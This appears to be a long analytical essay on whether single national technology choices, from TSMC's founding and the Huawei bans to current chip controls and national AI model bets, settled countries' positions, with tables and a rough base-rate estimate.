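### Did any of these choices prove decisive?

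Buying or refusing Huawei's equipment passes the first of the four checks for a decisive choice, because Ericsson, Nokia and in some places Samsung offered a real alternative at extra cost. It fails most of the rest. Britain slipped from the early lead it had hoped for to the European average, alongside countries that kept Huawei. Spectrum policy, subsidies and mergers explain the differences in 5G use better than the choice of supplier does. A government can also reverse its choice for a modest sum if it waits for the equipment to wear out.

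The chip controls of 2020 did more damage. For Huawei's phone business, they pass the first three checks because Washington could have chosen not to impose them, sales collapsed within months, and no other explanation fits the timing. They fail the fourth for sales in China, where Huawei rebuilt the business with domestic chips. Outside China, Huawei lost customers to Samsung, Apple and other Chinese brands and hasn't won most of them back, though it would have lost many of them anyway because its phones lacked Google apps.

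China's decision to build its own 3G standard delayed its networks by years, but it gave up on a separate standard for 4G and had one of the world's most advanced 5G networks a decade later. Each new generation of mobile technology gives countries a chance to reverse an earlier choice. Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson secure nearly two-thirds of the RAN market share* forecasts that operators will start installing 6G radios around 2028 or 2029, and every government that decided about Huawei in 2020 will then have to decide again.

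## How often has a single national choice decided the outcome?

Of the twelve choices in the table below, only Taiwan's founding of TSMC comes close to passing all four checks for a decisive choice. Most of the choices are commitments to a technology, but a few are trade measures or company decisions that people have praised or blamed in the same way. For choices that worked, the last column shows whether rivals would find it too costly to take away the gain.

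| Choice | Real alternative | Trend changed | Choice was the cause | Too costly to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union copies IBM, 1967–69 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Samsung enters memory chips, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US–Japan chip agreement, 1986 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Taiwan founds TSMC, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
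| European operators adopt GSM, 1987 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Japan adopts PDC, 1993 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| South Korea adopts CDMA, 1991–96 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| China builds its own 3G standard, 2000–09 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| European firms leave leading-edge chips, 2000s | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Britain bans Huawei from 5G, 2020 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US chip controls on Huawei, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

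### Verdicts open to dispute

TSMC is the only case on the list in which a national choice was probably decisive. State money wouldn't have been enough without Taiwan's other advantages, but it could still have been decisive if Taiwan wouldn't otherwise have had a large foundry. The government had to press local companies to invest, so without state backing Taiwan probably wouldn't have had one until much later.

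The European exit from leading-edge chips scores almost as well as TSMC, but it was a series of company decisions, so it's weak evidence that one choice can make a region lose its position. Samsung is rated only "partly" on causation because the 1986 chip agreement helped it so much. The chip controls are rated a clear "yes" on causation, but they were one government's choice about another country's company.

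The verdicts on PDC are "unclear" because there is so little evidence. Siemens had GSM at home and its share fell by just as much as Panasonic's, so Panasonic's small share of GSM phones may not be a result of its isolated home standard.

Someone who cares mainly about the fastest computers could change the Soviet "no" on the trend to "partly" because of the BESM-6. The "no" on causation is safer because East Germany did much better with the same IBM family.

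### Bets that left little behind

The usual list leaves out large bets that ended quietly. De Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul in 1966 to give France a computer maker that could compete with IBM. The government had hoped not to run the industry itself, but it became the funder, the entrepreneur and the client, according to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history that draws on the programme's archives. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* reports that the three largest commercial banks never bought a machine from the new national company, CII, and that the atomic energy authority insisted on the most powerful computers, whoever made them. Time reported that after nearly nine years the government approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the Paris subsidiary of an American firm.

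Brazil went further and closed part of its market. In June 1977 the government refused to let IBM, Burroughs, NCR and other foreign companies make minicomputers in the country, and relied on five small, new Brazilian firms (Evans 2017). A 1984 law gave the reserved market a legal basis for eight more years. The national industry was growing rapidly at the time, according to Seward. Luzio (1994), in *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry*, dates the protection from 1977 to 1992. When the protection ended, most of the Brazilian computer makers couldn't survive on their own, and local manufacturers used far fewer Brazilian components.

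The British government founded the chipmaker Inmos in 1978 with £50 million of public money. Its best-known product was the transputer, a processor that engineers could link in large numbers for parallel computing. The government sold its stake in 1984 to Thorn EMI, which sold the company to SGS-Thomson in 1989. Engineers admired the transputer, but faster ordinary processors overtook it, much as they did ICOT's machines.

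Britain had a much bigger success with a chip the state had not bet on. Acorn, a Cambridge company that made computers for homes and schools, designed the first ARM processor in the mid-1980s. In 1990 it spun off the business as a joint venture with Apple and an American chip firm. Nearly every smartphone now has an ARM-based processor, though the Japanese group SoftBank has controlled the company since 2016.

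The United States has kept about half of world chip sales without ever committing to one chip technology, though it did spend a lot of public money. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) note in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that the American military bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits made in 1965. But the army, navy and air force each paid for a different way of connecting more transistors before the silicon integrated circuit won. The military also required its contractors to share what they learned, so firms that had worked on a losing approach could switch to the winning one.

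### Why single decisions look decisive

Choosing cases by their outcome makes decisive choices look more common than they were. Suppose governments made a hundred large bets and ten of them settled their country's position. Historians retell eight of those ten, because they make good stories, and only twelve of the other ninety. A reader who knows only those twenty cases would think 40 percent of bets were decisive, when the true figure is 10 percent.

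Adding Plan Calcul, Brazil and Inmos reduces this selection bias a little, but people wrote books about those bets too. The bias can also work the other way, because the list would also miss any bet that succeeded so smoothly that people forgot there had been an alternative.

Hindsight is a separate error that affects how people judge each case after choosing it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different ending. People who heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who heard none did, even when it was false.

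Technology choices also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Taiwan's decision to license RCA's low-power CMOS process now looks shrewd, but in 1976 most of the industry preferred another process. Japan's Fifth Generation project now looks doomed, but in 1983 well-known American experts were urging their government to match it.

Documents from the time are the best protection against hindsight. Rameev's notes of the December 1969 meeting in Moscow, for example, record an argument about practical costs and delays. Sulim's verdict that the country had chosen the wrong path came later, when he knew the outcome.

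### A base rate from fifteen cases

The twelve choices in the table and the three forgotten bets make fifteen cases, which is enough for a rough base rate. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for estimating how likely an event is after a few trials:

estimate = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

where n is the number of cases and k is the number in which the event happened. It follows from assuming that, before looking at any cases, every frequency from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible. In practice it's like adding one imaginary decisive case and one imaginary indecisive case to the list, so a short list never gives an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

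If TSMC is the only decisive choice of the fifteen, the estimate is (1 + 1)/(15 + 2) = 2/17, or about 12 percent. The table shows the estimate for other ways of counting. The three doubtful cases are Samsung, the European exit and the chip controls on Huawei. The last column gives the range that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true frequency, given the same starting assumption.

| How to count | Cases | Decisive | Estimate | 95% range |
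|---|---|---|---|---|
| No case passes | 15 | 0 | 6% | 0–21% |
| Only TSMC passes | 15 | 1 | 12% | 2–30% |
| TSMC and the three doubtful cases pass | 15 | 4 | 29% | 11–52% |
| Drop the three doubtful cases, TSMC passes | 12 | 1 | 14% | 2–36% |
| Drop the three forgotten bets, TSMC and the doubtful cases pass | 12 | 4 | 36% | 14–61% |

Dropping the doubtful cases hardly changes the estimate, but counting them as decisive more than doubles it. The estimate therefore depends more on how the cases are judged than on the formula. No case in the first row is decisive, so its 6 percent comes entirely from Laplace's starting assumption.

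The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges. The calculation treats the cases as independent, but several involve the same industry, and TSMC gained partly at the expense of Europe and Japan. It also assumes the list is a fair sample. If we found forty more forgotten bets and none had decided the outcome, the estimate with TSMC would fall to 2/57, or 3.5 percent. Because people tend to remember the bets that were decisive, a starting estimate of about 10 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

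Decisive choices have been rare, but other bets could still be useful. South Korea's early move to CDMA gave its phone makers a start abroad, and Plan Calcul may have trained engineers who did good work elsewhere. These effects are much smaller than setting a country's position for decades.

### What statistical studies can add

Economists can get around the shortage of countries by comparing many industries within one country. The best example is *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025), which studies South Korea's drive to build up heavy industry between 1973 and 1979. The government targeted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Its main tool was subsidized credit, with interest rates on average 5 percentage points below those on benchmark loans.

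Lane uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in targeted industries with the change in others over the same years. If a targeted industry grew from 100 to 300 while an untargeted one grew from 100 to 200, the policy's estimated effect is the extra 100. This estimate is valid only if the two would have grown alike without the policy, so Lane checks that they were on similar paths before 1973. He also compares Korean industries with the same industries abroad.

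After 1973, output in the industries South Korea targeted grew over 100 percent more than output in other industries, and their output per worker ended up more than 15 percent higher. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to develop an export advantage. The gains lasted after the targeting ended, and some of the export gains appeared only in the 1980s.

These results are more convincing because the drive began for military reasons. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to do more of their own fighting, and South Korea had no arms industry. Planners chose industries that could supply one, though foreign lenders thought some of the projects were hopeless. The World Bank had helped block an early steel mill because it thought South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. But the planners also borrowed from Japan's earlier plans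 and picked industries they thought were within reach, so the choice was far from random.

Lane doesn't count what the drive cost or estimate its effect on the whole economy. According to *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Jaedo Choi and Andrei Levchenko found that firms with the average credit subsidy had 8.6 percent higher annual sales growth between 1982 and 2009 than comparable firms without one. But other research suggests that the cost was high. Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin found that much of the money went to less productive uses, probably because the big family-owned groups attracted most of the support. Without that waste, productivity in the targeted industries and regions would have been 40 percent higher in 1980.

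Research on Japan is less favorable to industrial policy. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) looked at how much support each industry got, relative to the average industry, in cheap loans, tax relief, subsidies and trade protection, and compared that with its later productivity growth. It found that a disproportionate amount of support went to slow-growing industries, and it found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

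Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, repeated the analysis for the 1990s and also found no robust link. When he left out mining, which had huge tax breaks and shrinking output, tax relief seemed to help productivity, but he suspects this was because the tax data lumped all kinds of machinery together.

It's hard to conclude from this that Japanese support was harmful, because governments often help industries that are already in trouble. A slow-growing industry with large subsidies might have done even worse without them. Pinkovskiy's data also put chips and computers in the same broad category as all other electrical machinery, so a project like the VLSI consortium could have worked very well without a visible effect on the data.

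Goldberg and colleagues study only chips. They estimate what chips should cost to make, given what else they know about the factories, and treat any unexplained cost advantage that a country's firms share as a sign of subsidy. On this measure, China's support was in line with other countries', given the size of its market. They also estimate that costs fall by about 22 percent with each doubling of output, close to the 20 percent Wright found in aircraft. However, some of the learning crosses borders through shared customers, suppliers and technology agreements. That weakens the case for lock-in, because a latecomer can benefit from the leader's experience if firms and governments allow it.

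In their history of the industry, Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that had developed without substantial foreign technology. Japan's MITI controlled which firms could license foreign technology, and intervened to get better terms in 40 percent of cases. South Korea and Taiwan got their technology mostly from American companies, and the US government regarded both as allies. China has tried similar policies since the 1960s with less success. Goldberg and colleagues cite research that attributes this to China's home market, which until the 2010s was too small to make foreign firms share what they knew. So a decision in Taipei or Seoul could be decisive only because of other decisions in America, which makes the third check harder to pass than it looks.

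These studies can show whether support affected the industries that received it, on average. They are much weaker evidence on whether one choice settled a country's position, because nobody can observe South Korea without the drive. Goldberg and colleagues plan to simulate what would have happened without subsidies but haven't done so yet. The drive Lane studied is also a poor example of a single choice, because it was a package of policies over six years. If it counted as a sixteenth case and passed, along with TSMC, the base rate would be 3/18, or 17 percent.

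### Ding's rival explanation

All of this assumes that a country's position depends on how well it does in a particular industry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this is wrong for the largest economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that the lasting advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well in combination with other inventions. The rival view is that a country gets ahead by dominating the leading sectors, the new industries that grow fastest.

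*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out Ding's evidence from three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics and engineers who could bring machinery into ordinary factories. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers faster and more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding attributes the difference to training, such as computer science degrees, that gives many ordinary engineers the relevant skills. He also tests the link between software skills and the spread of computers in a larger group of countries.

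The reviewers' most damaging objection is that the theory works mainly in retrospect. Daniel Drezner doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that Ding judges which training systems were effective by how things turned out, which is close to the error of choosing cases by their outcome. Ding replies that researchers can spot general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many fields have patents that mention them. He concedes that he hasn't specified which kinds of training system work, and says their form has changed with each revolution while their function has stayed the same.

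Wei and Solingen also think Ding neglects international factors, such as dependence on foreign platforms and standards. The history of chipmaking supports them, since so much depended on who was willing to share technology.

David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, because it had far fewer people. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total economy reached 71 percent. But these figures can't use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people, so with 85 percent of American income per person, its economy would have been only a little over 40 percent as large. The 71 percent mostly reflects the strong yen of those years. Kang seems right about this case, which leaves Ding with less evidence from the one revolution that involved computers.

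If Ding is right about the largest economies, single choices matter even less to them than the base rate suggests, because no government can create decades of engineering education with one decision. His theory is about national productivity, though, so a choice like the founding of TSMC could still determine who makes a particular product.

Brazil fits the theory well. Its reserved market gave the country some computer makers, but buyers paid much more than the world price, which slowed the spread of computers to everyone else. South Korea fits it less clearly. Lane found that industries that bought more from the targeted industries also grew faster and charged relatively lower prices, although those prices may already have been falling before 1973. South Korea's bet on a few sectors seems to have helped technology spread through the rest of manufacturing.

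## Which AI choices are countries treating as decisive now?

Governments' bets on AI fall into five groups. China is making its own AI chips under American export controls. The Gulf states and the EU want to buy foreign chips in bulk. Japan is trying to return to leading-edge chip manufacturing. France, South Korea and India are backing their own model developers. Some countries are adapting open-weight models from abroad. Ranking countries by Ding's measure, how widely a technology spreads, gives quite a different order from ranking them by what most governments are paying for, because the country where the largest share of people use AI is not the one with the most computers.

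### Where countries stood in late 2026

By October 2026, about 72 percent of the AI compute that companies had installed since 2022 was in the United States, about 10 percent was in China and about 18 percent was elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from an American research group. The location of compute is a poor indicator of who controls it, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

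China's figure is the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little about them is public. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

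Taiwan leads in production. One foundry there makes the processors that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korea makes most of the fast memory that sits beside these processors. American companies design most of the processors, so the United States does much better on revenue than on production.

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag, above all in hacking. They cite an American developer's finding from September that the newest model from China's Zhipu could write complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months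 earlier. That is still close to a six-month lag, but anyone could now download the Chinese model.

Ranking countries by how much they use AI gives the strangest order. Microsoft's researchers estimated that at the end of 2025 about 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 44 percent in France, 31 percent in South Korea, 28 percent in the United States and 16 percent in China. The estimates rely partly on data from Microsoft's own products, so they probably undercount use in China. Eurostat reported that 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025. The share was 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania.

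### How the American chip controls changed

The 2020 rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC applied to one company. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to all of China, but it has loosened and tightened the rules several times.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them |
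| October 2023 | Extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, and required licences for more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries |
| May 2025 | Announced, under a new president, that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
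| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries |

Washington's loosening of its controls in January 2026 put into effect a decision from the previous month. McGuire opposed it in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei couldn't catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should keep the controls.

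The tightening in November came after a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, three weeks after the United States had barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), it raised billions of dollars with China's Alibaba committed as its main customer, and spent the money on AI chips. Investigators suspect that it diverted some of the chips to China. It also rented computing in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

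The new rule covers that kind of renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance" for one data centre or a linked group of them. An H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule.

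Congress may go further. In early December, McGuire expected it to pass a law by the end of the year that would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and another that would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the best that Chinese chipmakers can still buy.

### China's bet on Ascend

By late 2026 the Chinese government was restricting American chips too. The United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from that generation in the three months to 25 October, but then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing had limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

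Those H200s amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, since an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips in 2026. China was therefore turning away about two-thirds as much computing power as its leading AI chip designer could produce in a year, at a time when its companies were short of compute.

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and slower ones. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, and the average Nvidia chip is between six and seven times as fast. Together these put Huawei's output below 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even that much depends on memory from several sources, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough of the high-bandwidth kind:

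| Ascend version | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese firms can make |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

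Huawei also relied on foreign factories for its processors. Many of those in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into the same area as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, about half the lag the CIA estimated for Soviet-bloc computers in the mid-1970s.

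Huawei has some ways round this. It joins chips in much larger groups than Nvidia does, 384 today and a planned 8,192, so that many weak chips can share a job. Outsiders can't judge how well the larger system will work, because Huawei hasn't published figures for traffic between distant chips. The 950DT may also be a better buy than its speed suggests. If it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves data from memory as fast per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia chip. Memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for some of the work of running a finished model.

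Increasing returns favor Nvidia's software, CUDA, over Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which is years behind. Engineers around the world write AI programs for CUDA, and the biggest AI companies expose weaknesses that Nvidia then fixes. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Washington and Beijing are both pushing Chinese companies onto Ascend, which gives Huawei the users it lacked. This resembles Arthur's subsidy to the losing technology, but it is unclear whether it is big enough to shift the Chinese market to Huawei permanently.

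Huawei's share of China's AI chip market has grown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia put his company's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 95 percent, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 percent and Huawei 28, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). By the autumn Huawei's Eric Xu was claiming that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Xu relied on Huawei's own data, but his claim could be true of a later period than the one IDC measured. Nvidia still dominates the training of the most capable models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

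Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, expect tighter controls to speed up the move to domestic chips but admit that the controls could also limit access to advanced computing. Epoch AI's figures show both effects, since the controls gave Huawei customers and then left it without enough memory and machines to supply them all.

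### Buying chips in the Gulf and the EU

The Gulf states are using their money, land and cheap energy to attract foreign AI companies. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for a group of companies that includes OpenAI and Oracle.

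The number of chips the UAE and Saudi Arabia can buy depends on Washington. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that both countries came under American chip licensing in 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about $40,000 a chip, the full allowance would cost each company $1.4 billion before buildings and power. The November 2026 rule restored the licensing requirement for both countries, which the abandoned Diffusion Rule had left unclear.

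It's too early to see economic results from the campuses. The UAE's high rate of AI use can't be a result of them, because the country already led Microsoft's ranking before Stargate UAE was due to open. The campuses' location has also turned out to be a risk. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

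A country that buys chips has to keep buying them to keep up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. A country that bought one million in 2026 would have more than 4 percent of that year's output, but its purchase would equal only about 1 percent of 2028 output. A country can therefore recover fairly easily from a bad purchase, but it also soon loses the advantage of a good one.

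The EU is planning "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build up to five of them, and by June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. Five such sites would hold about 500,000 chips, roughly a twelfth of the number Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. The sites are still at the planning stage. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to support them by making data centres easier to build, and in April 2025 the Commission said the act should help at least triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

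The case for Europe owning AI compute is partly about bargaining power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that already owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. Europeans might worry about a cut-off because the US Diffusion Rule, which a new administration dropped, would have let France and Germany buy AI chips freely but limited sales to Poland and Portugal. Gigafactories full of Nvidia chips would only partly protect Europe, because the chips would keep working after a cut-off but nobody in Europe could make replacements.

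### Rapidus and FugakuNEXT in Japan

Japan wants to make advanced chips itself. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. At the time, Japan's own processes had not advanced past about 40 nanometres. The companies put in ¥7.3 billion between them. By late 2025 the government had promised about ¥2.9 trillion, or roughly $19 billion, through fiscal 2027. That is more than fifty times what the Fifth Generation project cost, and about half of what TSMC invested in 2025.

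Rapidus started with technology from IBM and sent engineers to New York State to learn it, much as ITRI had sent trainees to RCA. In July 2025 it announced that it had made working 2-nanometre transistors at its pilot plant. It aims to begin volume production in 2027, about two years after TSMC. Finding customers is harder, and Intel's German project failed for lack of them even with a €10 billion subsidy. A chip designer that moves an order from TSMC to Rapidus takes a large risk on an unproven factory, but Rapidus needs such orders to gain the experience that would make it a safer choice.

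In supercomputers, by contrast, Japan has given up some independence. Its K computer, the world's fastest in 2011, used processors that Fujitsu designed and made in Japan. Fugaku, which led the world ranking from June 2020 until 2022, used processors that Fujitsu designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. For FugakuNEXT, due around 2030, the research institute RIKEN chose in August 2025 to combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia chips, which will do most of the AI arithmetic. The budget is about ¥110 billion, according to press reports, similar to that of the earlier machines.

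Fugaku's record helps to explain the change. In 2024 Japanese researchers used 13,824 of its processors to train a language model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. This was respectable engineering, but developers with ordinary Nvidia clusters had been training much larger models for years. RIKEN seems to have accepted what ICOT learned late, that special hardware has to beat a mass-market product that improves every year. Japan will depend on Nvidia for part of FugakuNEXT, but a domestic supplier will provide the rest, and Japan can choose again for the machine that follows.

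### Backing a national model developer

France's Mistral, founded in 2023, is the best-known national developer, although private investors have supplied most of its money. ASML, Europe's most important chip-equipment company, led a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, put in €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder. The French government has mainly contributed political support and public contracts.

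South Korea's government is running a contest to develop AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build models from scratch, with about ₩530 billion (roughly $380 million) of support and a target of matching 95 percent of the performance of the leading foreign models. It planned to drop teams at regular reviews until two remained. It used a similar method for memory chips in 1986, when it offered more credit to whichever company did best. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest search company, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. The government had decided that independence mattered, even if borrowing made a better product.

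India's programme is broader. In March 2024 the government approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and the largest part pays for compute that start-ups and researchers can use cheaply. One start-up, Sarvam, got 4,096 Nvidia H100s to train models for Indian languages. In February 2026 it presented two models, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

None of these countries has a frontier model. Their developers may still be useful for local languages, or for government work that officials don't want to send abroad. But training a national model on Nvidia chips gives a country control over that model, not over the chips it needs to train the next one. The money involved is also small for frontier development. Even China's six leading AI firms, with a far larger home market, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch AI's count.

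### Relying on other countries' open-weight models

Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper than training a new one. Singapore has budgeted S$70 million for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Recent versions started from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 the developers released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. They seem to have switched from one country's model to another's fairly easily.

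Two House committees think American companies will find Chinese AI models hard to replace. Their report, published on 20 November 2026, followed a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the warning as a prediction that Chinese models, once they take root, will take several years and billions of dollars to remove. In the report's foreword, the committees' chairmen use those figures to describe an earlier case, the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress paid rural carriers to remove. They believe "the same pattern is emerging" in AI, but write that replacing an AI model itself "can take months of work".

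The committees' best argument is that Chinese models can be hard to find. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then buy. A government that wanted to remove Chinese models might spend years just locating them. The committees recommend a list of components for AI products, which would help governments find the models, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

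The committees also expect the terms to get worse. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while state funds and subsidised compute support them, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Researchers at a Chinese state academy have written of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so the committees have grounds for suspecting such a strategy.

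The companies' own evidence suggests that Chinese models haven't made them very dependent so far. The longest replacement time in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) is from DoorDash, which estimated six months for one model inside a larger system. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and tested models from at least six Chinese developers, so it evidently changes models often. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but it runs them on servers in the United States. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

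A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer or the Chinese government does, whereas Huawei's base stations need software updates from the supplier for years. If cut off, the company would lose access to later versions, which would hurt only if nobody else offered a good replacement.

The cost of leaving also has two parts: the one-time cost of switching and the higher price of the replacement. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year running a Chinese model and would spend $3 million on an American one of the same quality. Replacing it takes ten engineers half a year, at a cost of $1.5 million. Over three years, leaving costs $4.5 million, of which $3 million is the higher price. That $3 million would disappear if an American developer released an equally cheap open-weight model. The committees find that no American model yet matches the Chinese ones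 on price and performance, and their first recommendation is to build one.

*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. As a state newspaper, Global Times has an obvious interest in that view, but the committees' own findings support the point about costs.

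The committees also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Criminals can download such models whether or not DoorDash uses one, so the attacks aren't evidence of lock-in. The risk of hidden flaws in a model is relevant to lock-in, because a company that found one would want to switch models within days. Even six months would then be too long to replace the model inside DoorDash's larger system.

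## What can the historical record tell a forecaster of national AI positions?

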